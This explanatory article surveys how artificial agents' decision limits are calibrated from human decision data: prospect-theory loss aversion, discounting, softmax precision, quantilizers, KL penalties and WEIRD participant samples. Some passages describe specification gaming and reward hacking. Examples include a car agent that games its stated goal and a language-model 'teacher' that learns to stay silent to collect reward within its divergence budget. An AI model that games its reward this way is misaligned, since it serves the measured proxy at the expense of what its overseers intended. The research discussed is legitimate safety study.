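# Which humans to calibrate artificial agents against: lay, expert and cross-cultural decision data

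## What does it mean to take an agent's decision limits from human data?

An artificial agent, meaning a computer system that chooses actions with little supervision, needs settings for how it treats a possible loss, a delay or the effort of looking further. Designers sometimes take these settings from measurements of how people decide. Suppose such an agent is offered a bet with an even chance of winning $15 or losing $10, which gains $2.50 on average. If the agent weighs each dollar lost as heavily as λ dollars gained, it values the bet at 0.5 × 15 − 0.5 × 10λ, or 7.5 − 5λ, and refuses whenever λ is above 1.5. The value of λ comes from the choices of the people who were measured, because the terms of the bet do not determine it.

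The best-known value comes from *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992), which estimated a median λ of 2.25 for 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford. The students chose between gambles and sure amounts over three one-hour sessions. An agent with that λ values the bet at −$3.75 and turns it down.

The λ in this example is a *decision bound*, a limit on how an agent chooses. Other bounds cap how long the agent deliberates or how far it may depart from usual conduct. The students are the *reference population*, the group whose decisions provide the data. *Calibration* means setting the agent's parameters so that its choices match those of the reference population or stay within their range.

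### Bounded rationality

The idea that a theory of choice should include the limits of the chooser owes most to the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon. His 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* describes the "economic man" of standard theory, who has ample knowledge, stable preferences and the skill to calculate which action ranks highest. Simon saw no evidence that people perform such calculations in choices that are at all complex, and he proposed a model that fits the information and computing capacity organisms have. Decision making with limited time, information and computing power is now called *bounded rationality*, a term that Competition Policy International, which reprinted the paper, dates to Simon's 1957 book *Models of Man*.

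Simon's main device is the *aspiration level*, the boundary between a satisfactory outcome and an unsatisfactory one. A person selling a house might set it at $15,000. Offers arrive one at a time, and the seller must answer each before seeing the next, so the seller takes the first offer that reaches the level. Simon called this *satisficing*. It takes much less work than computing the best acceptance price for each day, which would require the probabilities of offers in every later period. A satisficing seller starts with a high level and adjusts it as offers come in. The difference is larger in chess, where eight moves by each player allow roughly 10²⁴ legal variations. When Simon tried two middle-game positions, looking for a good move instead of the best one, he could cut the lines of play to fewer than 100.

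In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) explained that aspiration levels rise where good alternatives are plentiful and fall in harsher environments. An aspiration level measured in one market therefore reflects that market as well as the people in it, and a designer who copies the number into an agent working elsewhere may give that agent the wrong aspiration level.

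Human data matter more to a theory of bounded rationality than to the classical theory. Simon called behaviour *substantively rational* when it suits given goals within given conditions. Under that definition, the goal is all we need to learn about the decision maker, because the environment determines the rest. A bounded decision maker also has an aspiration level, a set of options that come to mind and an order of search, and these can differ from person to person. In his Nobel lecture, Simon describes how he and a colleague, Dearborn, gave businessmen a description of a company and asked them to identify its main problem. Most sales and accounting executives identified a sales problem, while most manufacturing executives identified a problem of internal organisation.

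Bounded rationality is a reason to give an agent limits that suit its own information and computing power, but it doesn't show that those limits should be human. A designer who takes limits from people needs another reason for doing so. Simon's bounds were those of the organism making the choice, and he expected computers to have different ones. In his 1955 paper, he guessed that a computer and a person would show opposite strengths and weaknesses on the same intelligence test.

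### The parameters

Four numbers recur in what follows. The *loss aversion* coefficient λ comes from prospect theory, a description of how people choose between risky options that Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979. (The demonstrations in that first paper, *Prospect Theory*, used the answers of students and university faculty to hypothetical problems.) The theory measures outcomes as gains and losses from a reference point, usually the present state of affairs. In the 1992 version the value of an outcome x is

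v(x) = xᵅ for a gain, and v(x) = −λ(−x)ᵅ for a loss.

The exponent α makes each further dollar count for slightly less. Its median among the students was 0.88 for both gains and losses. A λ above 1 means that losses count for more than equal gains (loss aversion), a λ of 1 means that they count the same, and a λ below 1 means that losses count for less (loss tolerance). Prospect theory also replaces probabilities with decision weights. In the curves Tversky and Kahneman fitted, a 50% chance has a weight of about 0.42 for a gain and 0.45 for a loss.

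The opening example left out α and the decision weights, and both change the λ at which the agent starts to refuse the bet. That λ is about 1.43 with α at 0.88, and about 1.32 with the decision weights as well. Because λ was fitted together with the other parameters, a designer who copies only the 2.25 does not quite reproduce the students' choices. The students' raw answers are easier to transfer to an agent. The median student wanted a possible gain of $61 to accept an even chance of losing $25, and $202 to accept an even chance of losing $100.

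The figure of 2.25 has been used for many years, although it rests on little data. *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2021) lists a series of behavioural finance simulations, from 2001 to 2020, that used it as an input. The version published in 2024 pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles and put the mean at 1.955, with a 95 percent probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. The working paper also cites lower figures from other ways of pooling, including a basic estimate of 1.49 from a review of consumer brand choice and an average of 1.31 from a reanalysis of raw data from 17 articles. Under the simple rule of the opening example, an agent with either of those lower values takes the bet and an agent with 1.955 or 2.25 refuses it, so the choice of summary can matter as much as the choice of people.

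The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much a later reward counts now. A reward t steps ahead has weight γᵗ. At γ = 0.5, a reward ten steps away keeps about 0.1 percent of its value, at 0.9 about 35 percent, and at 0.99 about 90 percent. Discounting is standard in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. Loss aversion is an optional addition. Prashanth, Jie and colleagues (2015), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory Meets Reinforcement Learning*, designed algorithms for agents that pursue prospect-theory values. He (2026), in *Incorporating Cognitive Biases into Reinforcement Learning for Financial Decision-Making*, built a simple trading agent with both a discount factor and a loss-aversion coefficient, λ. The agent multiplied every fall in the value of its portfolio by λ, and He justified a value near 2 by the human evidence. Neither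 human-like loss aversion nor any particular γ reliably improved trading. But the simulated prices followed a random walk, which has no pattern to exploit, so the experiment illustrates the method and provides little evidence about its merits.

An agent with an *aspiration level* accepts the first option whose value reaches that level, as the house seller does. The level therefore limits how long the agent deliberates as well as the quality it accepts. If one option in five is good enough and the options arrive in random order from a large supply, the agent examines five on average. Raising the level until only one in ten qualifies doubles that average to ten.

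*Choice precision*, β, says how reliably an agent picks the option it values more. It belongs to the *softmax* rule, under which the probability of choosing option i, with value Vᵢ, is

P(i) = exp(βVᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βVⱼ),

where the sum runs over all the options. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, give the extremes: at β = 0 choice is random, and as β grows without limit the agent always takes the best option. With two options only the difference in value counts, as the rearranged formula in *A new model of decision processing in instrumental learning tasks* makes plain. The better option then has probability 1 / (1 + exp(−βd)), where d is the difference. For a difference of 1, β = 1 picks the better option 73 percent of the time and β = 3 picks it 95 percent of the time.

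β is linked to satisficing. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives the softmax rule as the description that assumes the least about a person whose choices are, on average, within some margin of the best available. A wider margin gives a lower β. This notion of satisficing is looser than Simon's, since it involves no search and no stopping point.

A β estimated from human data can be interpreted only alongside the scale of the values used with it, because halving β and doubling all the values leaves every choice probability unchanged. A low β can also have several causes. Wilson and Collins mention mistakes and deliberate exploration, and they recommend a separate model for participants who press buttons at random because they have stopped paying attention. Without that check, a designer may calibrate an agent to the participants' inattention.

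### Prediction, delegation and restraint

One reason to give a machine numbers from human data is to predict people. A robot that learns what people want treats their choices as evidence, and β determines how much weight each choice carries. Jeon and colleagues count even switching the robot off as a choice, because the person could have let it continue. The same model of choice underlies reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on people's comparisons between outputs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that the common formula in effect sets β to 1. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes varying β so that comparisons likely to reflect bias count for less.

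When human data is used for prediction, the right reference population is the people whose behaviour, including their mistakes, the agent has to predict. Data used this way need not limit the agent's own behaviour. For example, a self-driving car can predict that a pedestrian will hesitate without being designed to hesitate in the same way.

Another reason to take an agent's decision limits from human data is so that it can act on someone's behalf. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, imagine two diners who both value a popular restaurant more than twice as highly as a mediocre one, and who agree that the chance of getting a table at the popular one is about 50 percent. One tries for the popular restaurant and the other books the mediocre one. An assistant that knows their tastes and the odds still can't tell which restaurant to choose for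 each diner, because it doesn't know their attitudes to risk.

Whether an agent should copy those attitudes is disputed. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish *proxy agents*, which represent a user and should reproduce the user's attitude to risk, from *off-the-shelf tools*, whose attitude the developer sets or tightly constrains to get good results. The dispute depends largely on whether people care about risk for its own sake. Suppose a cautious client learns that a financial adviser gambled the client's retirement savings and won. A client who was cautious only as a means to having money has lost nothing, but one who minds the gamble itself has reason to object despite the win. Copying people's short-term caution can also defeat their long-term aims, because people who choose the safe option in every single investment will very probably end up with much less than a mixed portfolio would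 have earned.

It seems that a proxy agent should be calibrated to its user alone, but there may be little or no data on that user. One option that Clatterbuck and colleagues list is to calibrate the agent to attitudes common in the user's part of the population, though someone then has to decide which part that is.

Decision limits can also serve to restrain an agent. Some drivers would happily go 30 miles an hour over the speed limit, and Clatterbuck and colleagues consider it unacceptable for an automated car to oblige them. They propose deference with guardrails, in which the agent follows its user's attitude to risk unless that attitude is unreasonable. Human data can help to place the guardrail, but this takes data on the edge of the distribution rather than a typical value. If 2.25 is the median λ, about half the students were less loss averse than that, and few people would call all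 of them reckless. Brown and colleagues point out that Tversky and Kahneman reported no measure of spread for λ, so their widely copied number is a poor source for a guardrail. Deciding where reasonable caution ends also requires a judgment about acceptable risk, which behavioural data can inform but not replace.

Whether a low or a high β is safer depends on what it is used for. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types* (2022) shows that a robot which assumes too high a β becomes overconfident and interprets people's mistakes as what they want, so a low value is the cautious choice when in doubt. A low β is not cautious in the rule that governs the agent's own actions, because at β = 1 the agent takes the worse of the two options in the earlier example 27 percent of the time.

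### The candidate populations

University students and crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, are the easiest to measure, but most research participants come from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. The general public includes many of the people an agent will serve or put at risk, and researchers can study it using samples that resemble a country's adult population. Experts have long experience of a task, such as flying aircraft or sorting emergency patients by urgency, and a designer might prefer their data where skill matters more than typical behaviour. Cross-cultural data become relevant when the same agent operates in more than one country, because its designer must then choose between one set of numbers for everyone and a separate set for each place.

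## How does a measurement of people become a limit on an agent?

A measurement of people becomes a limit on an agent in five steps. Someone recruits a sample of people, gives them a task, chooses a mathematical model of choice, fits that model to what they did, and turns the result into a constraint. Each step partly determines whose behaviour counts, but the agent's final settings may not record the decisions made along the way.

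### From the sample to the constraint

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, took the first four steps when they estimated how far ahead people plan while crossing a simulated street or overtaking on a simulated highway. Their *sample* was 52 people for the street, with six others excluded, and 47 for the highway. The highway data came from an earlier team, which had compared people's driving with their self-reported impulsivity, so a designer who sets a car's planning depth from these data relies on that team's choice of drivers. The head counts are in the paper, but readers won't see them where someone cites the planning depth alone.

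The *task* shapes what those people do. Highway participants scored points at a rate that grew with the square of their speed, and a collision ended the round without hurting anyone, so a driver who keeps a long gap on a real road has good reason to close it in this game. Readers can't tell from the term "planning depth" how the game was scored.

The *choice model* determines which differences between people a study can detect. Kim and colleagues used inverse reinforcement learning, which uses people's behaviour to infer the rewards they seem to pursue. The standard version treats people as if they added up rewards over the whole future. Kim and colleagues instead let the depth of planning change with the situation, and their model predicted 71.8 percent of highway actions in rounds not used for fitting, against 62.9 percent for the standard version. For the highway, the model allowed only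 depths of 12, 16, 20 and 24 steps, or 2.4 to 4.8 seconds, so it couldn't represent a driver who looks one second ahead. The discount factor was 0.99 for everyone, so the model could represent an impatient driver only as someone with different rewards or a different planning depth.

*Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) describes this step in general terms. A *planner* turns parameters into behaviour, and an *inverse planner* infers parameters from observed behaviour. The modeller fixes some parameters, called normative, in advance and learns the others, called descriptive, from the data. Running the planner with the learned parameters gives a projection of what the people did, a version of it that the model can express. An agent built from these parameters reproduces the projection. Behaviour for which the model has no parameter ends up as noise or distorts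 the parameters it does have.

The choice of *estimate* determines how much each person counts. Tversky and Kahneman's median λ of 2.25 weighted their 25 students equally. A model fitted to a pool of recorded actions usually weights people by how many actions each one contributed. In a game that ends at the first collision, a driver who crashes early contributes fewer actions and so counts for less. This weighting can't be seen once the result is reduced to one number.

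The designer sets the *constraint* by deciding whether the number is a target, a ceiling or a floor. A planning depth of 24 steps could be any of the three. After that, people who deal with the agent can't tell whom the number was measured from unless the designer recorded its source.

### Copying a fitted parameter

The simplest way to calibrate an agent to people is to copy the measured number, as in the trading agent with a λ near 2. This works only if the parameter plays the same role in the agent as it did in the choices it was estimated from. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, show why this matters for β, which measures choice precision. They distinguish three ways a person can inform a robot: demonstrating a task, comparing two attempts at it, and stopping the robot midway. Comparing may be much easier than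 demonstrating, so modeling the same person may require a higher β for comparisons. A designer who wants a human β therefore has to specify what people were doing when it was measured.

To measure β, Ghosal and colleagues tell people what to aim for. In their experiments, each real or simulated person pursues four known reward functions and gives five responses for each. The estimate is the β that makes those 20 responses most likely. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that the data can't determine β without known rewards. Ghosal and colleagues use the estimate to interpret people, but the same caution applies to an agent that acts on a copied β.

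### Staying close to a base distribution

A designer can also leave the agent's goal alone and limit how far its actions may depart from what people do. This requires a *base distribution*, which gives the probability of each action the reference population might take in the situation. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed such an agent, the *quantilizer*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. The agent ranks the actions in the base distribution by how well they serve its goal, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of these at random, with the same relative odds as in the base distribution. At q = 1 it imitates people, and as q shrinks towards 0 it approaches an agent that takes the action people might take that best serves its goal.

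The appeal of the quantilizer is a guarantee about harms that the designer forgot to write into the goal. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the property behind it. If people take action a with probability D(a), the quantilizer takes it with probability at most D(a)/q. Let c(a) be the cost of the action, which may be unknown but is never negative. Then

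expected cost for the agent ≤ Σ c(a) D(a)/q = (1/q) × expected cost for the base distribution.

With q = 0.1, the agent's expected loss is at most ten times the people's, and with q = 0.01 it is at most a hundred times.

The limit on an agent's harm depends on which people supply the base distribution. In an invented example, a designer sets q = 0.1 and can choose between two populations. If the designer chooses the one whose members cause harm in 0.5 percent of cases, the agent's chance of causing harm is at most 5 percent. With the other, whose members cause harm in 2 percent of cases, the ceiling is 20 percent. Bringing that back down to 5 percent would require raising q to 0.4, which would make the agent imitate people much more closely. With q = 0.1, the agent reaches the ceiling only if every harmful action ranks in the top tenth for its goal, which can happen when damaging shortcuts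 score well. If all the harmful actions rank below the top tenth, the agent causes no harm.

The guarantee covers only one choice, so an agent that quantilizes twice in a row with q = 0.1 can make a particular pair of actions up to 100 times as likely as people would. MIRI also mentions poor behaviour in repeated games, and stresses that much depends on how the designer specifies the base distribution. A very good model of one person in one situation may predict a single action almost with certainty, which leaves the agent almost nothing to choose from. Pooling many people gives the agent more actions to choose from, but some of them are what the most reckless people do.

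Carey tested quantilizers on three simple computer tasks in which the stated goal differed from the real one. In one, a car had to reach a finishing line, but the stated goal rewarded it for being far to the right. An agent that maximised the stated goal stayed on the right-hand hill and never finished. Quantilizers did better on the real goal than maximisers in all three tasks. They did worse than plain imitation in two tasks and clearly better in one, a hopping robot, when q was 0.01. The theoretical guarantee applied only to the third task, a pinball game, and quantilizers did not do best there. Carey's reference populations were very small. The experimenter alone played all 901 rounds of the car task, and the demonstrations for the hopping robot came from the author and one student volunteer.

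Language models use a softer version of the same idea. Their training subtracts a penalty for *KL divergence*, which measures how far the agent's action probabilities π lie from base probabilities b:

KL(π‖b) = Σ π(a) ln[π(a)/b(a)].

Suppose an agent takes some action half the time. If people take it a quarter of the time, the divergence is about 0.14, and if they take it once in a thousand times, it is about 2.8. If they never take it, the divergence is infinite. This kind of penalty is therefore largest for actions that people in the reference population rarely or never take.

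In practice the base is a model trained on people's behaviour, and staying close to the model does not guarantee staying close to the people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, prove this with a small example. Suppose that people never take a certain action, but the model gives it a small probability because the training data don't rule it out. An agent that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from the model and infinite divergence from the people. The difference matters most in unprecedented situations, where a careful model has to give some probability to many possibilities, especially simple ones. A reward-seeking agent can exploit them to gain reward. More training data brings the model closer to the people, but Cohen and colleagues show that a designer can safely loosen the limit only extremely slowly as the data grow, because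 even a huge record of human conduct leaves simple events that have never happened.

Cohen and colleagues also trained a language model, Mixtral, to play a teacher whose reward was the positive tone of a student's replies. Each conversation had a fixed total divergence from the original model, either 10 or 20 units. With 20 units, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and continuing the silence once it had begun used very little divergence. With 10 units, the teacher also shifted towards silence, but less completely. A divergence of 10 corresponds roughly to behaviour that appears once in 22,000 conversations, and they doubt that real teachers fall silent even that often. Another language model, acting as judge, preferred the original teacher to the 20-unit teacher 89 percent of the time. The setting is artificial,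 but it shows that an agent can stay within its limit and still behave as few people in the data would.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious base. It gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any still-plausible model of the people, and the leftover probability is the chance that the agent asks a human for help. If one of those models describes the people correctly, an agent that stays close to this base is guaranteed to stay close to the people's behavior. Nobody yet knows how to compute the base at a practical scale.

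### Limiting the computing budget

Limits on deliberation can come from behaviour too. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, assume that people run a search procedure which can stop at any moment and still give an answer. For every possible stopping point, the procedure predicts a set of choice probabilities. Each group of people then gets its own distribution over stopping points, chosen so that the group's actual choices become as likely as possible:

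P(action | group) = Σ P(budget | group) × P(action | budget, goal).

Softmax choice lacks this structure because it makes an action's probability depend on the action's value but not on how hard that value is to discover. Jacob and colleagues give the example of a maze walker who prefers an orange star to a blue one but goes to the blue one when the orange one is hard to find. A search model can explain both choices by the walker's limited ability to look ahead.

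Their chess study used about 75,000 moves by human players, along with each player's Elo rating (a measure of strength) and the time allowed for the game. The search procedure was Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations one position at a time, so the budget is the number of positions explored. The search relied on a neural network trained on about 6 million human moves. The inferred budget rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed, so it reflects the situation as well as the player.

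| Model of the players | Moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Imitation without search | 42.06% |
| Search with the same budget of 100 for everyone | 43.64% |
| Search with a separate exploration setting for each rating group | 43.77% |
| Search with a separate budget for each rating group | 44.17% |

The gain from separate budgets is about half a percentage point, so the budgets are more useful for describing how groups differ than for predicting any particular move. In a test with simulated maze walkers, the method recovered the true budgets almost perfectly, but those walkers followed exactly the procedure the method assumes.

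Jacob and colleagues inferred budgets to model people. A designer who wanted a human-sized limit could stop an agent's search at the same number, but would have to choose between the budgets of weak and strong players. The number would not apply to other software, because it is a count of the positions examined by one algorithm with one neural network. An agent with a better network would play better chess on the same budget.

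### Matching a human benchmark

A benchmark sets a standard for an agent's results without constraining its inner workings, as when a driving regulation compares an automated vehicle with a reference driver. *Apprenticeship learning*, a branch of machine learning, applies the same idea in training, where the agent aims for a total reward as high as the expert's but doesn't have to take the same actions. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) cites a 2007 method by Syed and Schapire that can exceed this standard by finding a policy better than the human's.

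Measurements of a human population limit an agent by setting its pass mark, which can change a lot depending on how the results are summarised. In another invented example, 90 of 100 drivers each have one crash per million kilometres and the other ten have 11 each. The average is two, so an automated car that matches it crashes twice as often as nine drivers in ten. The pass mark also limits only what the test measures, so an agent can match a human crash rate by driving in ways that no human does.

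### Telling wants from mistakes

All four routes start with what people did. A designer who wants to serve people, or to leave out their errors, also needs to know what they were trying to do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the designer can't infer this from behaviour alone.

They divide a person into a *reward function* R, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner* p, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's skill and bias. Observers see only the resulting behaviour, π = p(R). For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Suppose someone turns down the bet from the previous section, which offers an even chance of winning $15 or losing $10. This person may understand the odds and mind losses more than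 1.5 times as much as gains, or may weigh gains and losses equally and wrongly believe that the chance of losing is above 60 percent. An agent acting for this person should refuse such bets in the first case and accept them in the second.

More data of the same kind doesn't help, because the result holds even for an observer who can predict the person perfectly. Scientists usually choose between competing explanations by preferring the simplest, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Some very short explanations are absurd. In one, the person wants nothing and merely carries out the behaviour. In another, the person's only want is to do exactly what they do. A further explanation reverses every want and has the person always choose what they like least. It predicts the same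 behaviour as the sensible explanation and is almost exactly as short.

The weaker part of the argument is Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones. They support it by observing that human biases are intricate and that nobody has found a simple theory of them. A critic can reply that an intricate explanation may still be the shortest one available for intricate behaviour, and that the same reasoning would stop physicists from using simplicity to separate the laws of nature from the universe's initial conditions. This reply has some force against the conjecture, but less against the reversed explanation, since reversing every sign adds almost nothing to the length.

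The result matters more for some routes than for others. It matters little for prediction, because explanations that fit equally well predict the same behaviour. A base distribution can also be built from behaviour without knowing the motives behind it, though the quantilizer still needs a goal, which the distribution doesn't supply. Fitted parameters are affected more, because a λ of 2.25 fits the students' choices whether it reflects a preference or an error. Jacob and colleagues could infer chess players' budgets because they assumed that everyone wants to win, and under that assumption a parent who lets a child win would appear to have a small budget.

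Someone therefore has to judge which choices are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann call such judgments *normative assumptions* and point out that these vary too. Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Slovic and Tversky found in 1974 that people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A decision bound can thus depend both on the people whose choices provide the data and on the people who decide which of those choices were errors. Studies describe the first group in their methods sections, but the second group is often just the researchers.

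### When the assumed precision is wrong

The most common normative assumption is a value of β. Suppose a person prefers option A to option B by one unit of value, and a robot starts out with no idea which one the person prefers. The person then picks B by mistake. If the robot assumes β = 1, it now assigns a 27 percent probability to the person preferring A. If it assumes β = 3, it assigns only 5 percent. If a bias makes the person pick B three times in a row, the probability falls to 5 percent with β = 1 and to about one in 8,000 with β = 3. A lower β makes the robot slower to mistake an error for a preference, but it can't prevent this when the person keeps making the same error.

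Ghosal and colleagues measured the damage with simulated people who gave feedback about routes through a grid of coloured squares. One learner used the default β = 1, another used a β fitted in the calibration described above, and a third was given the true value. They scored each learner by the reward lost by acting on what it had inferred. When the simulated people made many errors, the fitted learner did much better than the default one and about as well as the one given the true value. Fitting β also helped when the errors came from systematic biases, and in a study with real people.

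Ghosal and colleagues also explain why a low guess of β is safer. If a person never errs, the true reward remains among the best explanations at any β, but after an error its likelihood falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern in simulations that paired four kinds of demonstrator, from random to optimal, with learners that assumed each of the four β values. With few demonstrations, the learners did best when they assumed a demonstrator less rational than the real one.

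The choice model can have the wrong form as well as the wrong β. According to *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), Skalse and Abate proved in 2022 that a learner with a wrong model of behaviour almost always infers a wrong reward. The size of the error depends on the case, and a fitted β can evidently keep the loss small.

### Replies to the result

Jarrett and colleagues accept that a modeller must assume something, but they say it doesn't have to be perfect rationality. A researcher studying doctors could assume what the doctors want and learn how flexible or biased they are. The results depend on that assumption, but separating normative from descriptive parameters at least lets others see it.

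Calibration is a more practical solution. An experimenter who tells people what to aim for knows the reward and can measure their errors. The resulting β is valid for other tasks only if people pursue their own goals about as reliably as assigned ones. That is doubtful for decisions that involve higher stakes or stronger feelings than a task on a grid of coloured squares.

*Supervised Reward Inference* learns the link between behaviour and reward from data, so the designer doesn't have to write down a model of human error. But supervised learning needs examples with known answers, so someone must still say what the people in those examples wanted.

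Many of these methods also assume that people's way of choosing is fixed over time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* points this out about earlier work that modelled people's errors. People who are new to a task change as they practise, so a β or a planning depth measured in their first hour may describe how they learn more than how they will eventually decide.

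## Who takes part in decision experiments, and do they decide like the wider public?

Most participants in decision experiments are university students from rich Western countries. In *The Weirdest People in the World?*, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) called these countries WEIRD and argued that people from them, especially American students, may be among the worst to use for generalising about humans. How much this matters for a decision bound depends on the parameter. American students differ sharply from other Americans in their attitudes to losses.

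### Who the participants are

Henrich and colleagues start from the psychologist Jeffrey Arnett's analysis of leading journals in six branches of psychology from 2003 to 2007. In the studies he examined, 68 percent of participants came from the United States and 96 percent from Western industrialised countries, which hold about 12 percent of the world's population. Where participants live largely depends on where researchers work, and 73 percent of the first authors were at American universities.

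The samples were narrow within each country too. In the leading journal of social psychology, 67 percent of the American samples and 80 percent of those from other countries consisted entirely of undergraduates in psychology courses. Henrich and colleagues estimated that a random American undergraduate was more than 4,000 times as likely to take part as a random person from outside the West.

Little changed in the following decade. In audits published in 2017 and 2018, Nielsen, Hruschka, Rad and their colleagues found that more than 90 percent of participants came from the United States, Canada and a few western European countries. The rest of the world, with about 87 percent of the population, supplied 5 to 8 percent of participants.

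Research on loss aversion draws on a somewhat wider range of participants. The 150 papers that Brown and colleagues pooled to get their mean λ of 1.955 contain 185 separate studies. About 49 percent of these recruited from universities, including staff as well as students, and 34 percent recruited from the general population. Another 7 percent studied farmers, and one study used capuchin monkeys. Europe supplied 42 percent of the studies, North America 30 percent and Africa 4 percent. The mean λ therefore reflects more than student behaviour, though students and university staff influence it more than any other group.

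### The comparisons behind the WEIRD label

A narrow sample is a problem only if people outside it decide differently. To check this, Henrich and colleagues reviewed evidence on processes that researchers had usually treated as universal, leaving out traits already expected to vary, such as personality and personal values. They grouped the evidence into four comparisons, each narrower than the last: industrialised against small-scale societies, Western against other industrialised societies, Americans against other Westerners, and American students or graduates against other Americans.

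Their most striking example from small-scale societies is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. In the 1960s Segall, Campbell and Herskovits measured how much longer one line had to be before people in 16 societies judged the two equal. American undergraduates needed a difference of about a fifth, the largest of any group, while San foragers in the Kalahari needed no detectable difference.

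Americans can differ even from people in other Western countries. In a survey of six Western countries, only the Americans preferred a choice of 50 ice cream flavours to a choice of ten. People who want many options may not search through them all, but the result is a reason not to set an agent's deliberation limit from American data alone.

The comparison within the United States is the closest to a designer's usual problem of whether cheap student data can replace data on the public. In the *dictator game*, one person divides a sum of money with a stranger who has no say. Adults in Missouri gave away 47 percent on average and first-year students gave 32 percent, so an agent calibrated on the students would give less than one calibrated on the adults. Henrich and colleagues found that students were also consistently less generous in games of trust and cooperation.

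Age may explain part of the difference. Offers in such games keep rising during the university years and level off at about age 24, while trust in other players grows until nearly 30. Students also react more to how an experiment is run. When the researchers ran the dictator game so that even they couldn't tell who had given what, the change affected students' offers far more than those of other adults. A designer who uses student data may therefore be measuring more of the laboratory's influence, along with the students' preferences.

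Peterson's 2001 review, which Henrich and colleagues cite, combined results from more than 7,000 studies and 650,000 people. About half of the effects differed in size or direction between students and other adults. There was no clear pattern in which effects differed, so a designer can't tell in advance whether a parameter estimated from students will hold for other adults.

### Criticism of the label

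Henrich and colleagues could use only existing comparisons, and researchers seldom run a study to confirm a similarity they take for granted. Apart from work covered in their first two comparisons, Henrich's team found no research programme that had shown Americans to resemble other Westerners, and they suspected that researchers thought such work not worth the effort. Their review therefore probably contains a larger share of differences than a random selection of tasks would. It still establishes that large differences exist, including in processes that seemed too basic to vary.

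Baumard and Sperber (2010), in *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, agree that the choice of participants is too narrow but question what some comparisons between societies measure. They suggest that people in different societies may behave differently in economic games because they understand the situation differently, rather than because of any deep psychological difference. Two people with the same sense of fairness could make different offers in the dictator game if one sees it as a gift between neighbours and the other as a windfall. If they are right, a designer who copies an offer from such a game needs to know how the players understood it, because the offer may not apply where people would understand the situation differently.

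Henrich and colleagues warned that their four comparisons do not form a single scale, and they took no position on what causes the differences. Other researchers have nonetheless built indexes of how WEIRD a country is, or treated "non-WEIRD" as one kind of society, although a forager in the Kalahari and an office worker in Seoul may have little in common beyond living outside the West. A designer who knows only that a sample is WEIRD cannot tell whether its λ is too high or too low for the people the agent will serve. Finding out requires measuring both groups on the same task.

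### One bet, offered to students and the public

In *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024) offered people a choice between nothing and an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12. Sixty percent of a representative sample of 1,000 American adults took the bet, compared with 28 percent of 437 students at the University of Pittsburgh.

Both groups answered online and played for points they could turn into money or gift cards, earning about $10 on average. Losses came out of points that everyone received beforehand. The public sample came from a panel run by the polling company YouGov, which reaches less educated people whom laboratories and crowdsourcing sites often miss.

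With linear values, the bet is worth

0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 12λ = 5 − 6λ,

so an agent accepts it only if λ is below 5/6, or about 0.83. An agent with the meta-analytic mean of 1.955 values it at −$6.73 and refuses. Curved values hardly alter this. If gains and losses have the same exponent α, the threshold is (10/12)ᵅ, which is 0.85 for the α of 0.88 that Tversky and Kahneman estimated and stays below 1 for any positive α. On this model, and with equal weights on the two outcomes, everyone who takes the bet is loss tolerant.

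The bet also loses a dollar on average, so the more representative λ leads to the worse decision here. An agent that follows the majority of the public takes the bet every time and can expect to lose $100 over 100 rounds, while an agent that follows the majority of the students declines it and loses nothing.

An agent with a λ of 1.955 also refuses the first section's bet of +$15 or −$10, which gains money on average, so students aren't necessarily better judges of bets. An agent with a λ of exactly 1 would accept this bet and refuse the one that loses money on average.

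Chapman and colleagues found a similar trade-off within the public sample when they compared the top and bottom thirds on a short test of reasoning. The high scorers took fewer of the losing bets they saw than the low scorers did (35 percent against 60 percent), but they also took fewer of the winning ones (65 percent against 74 percent). Across all the questions, the high scorers chose the option with the better average 66 percent of the time and the low scorers 56 percent. Fewer than one participant in fifty did so on more than 18 of the 20 questions. Neither group is a good model for an agent whose only aim is to make money on small bets.

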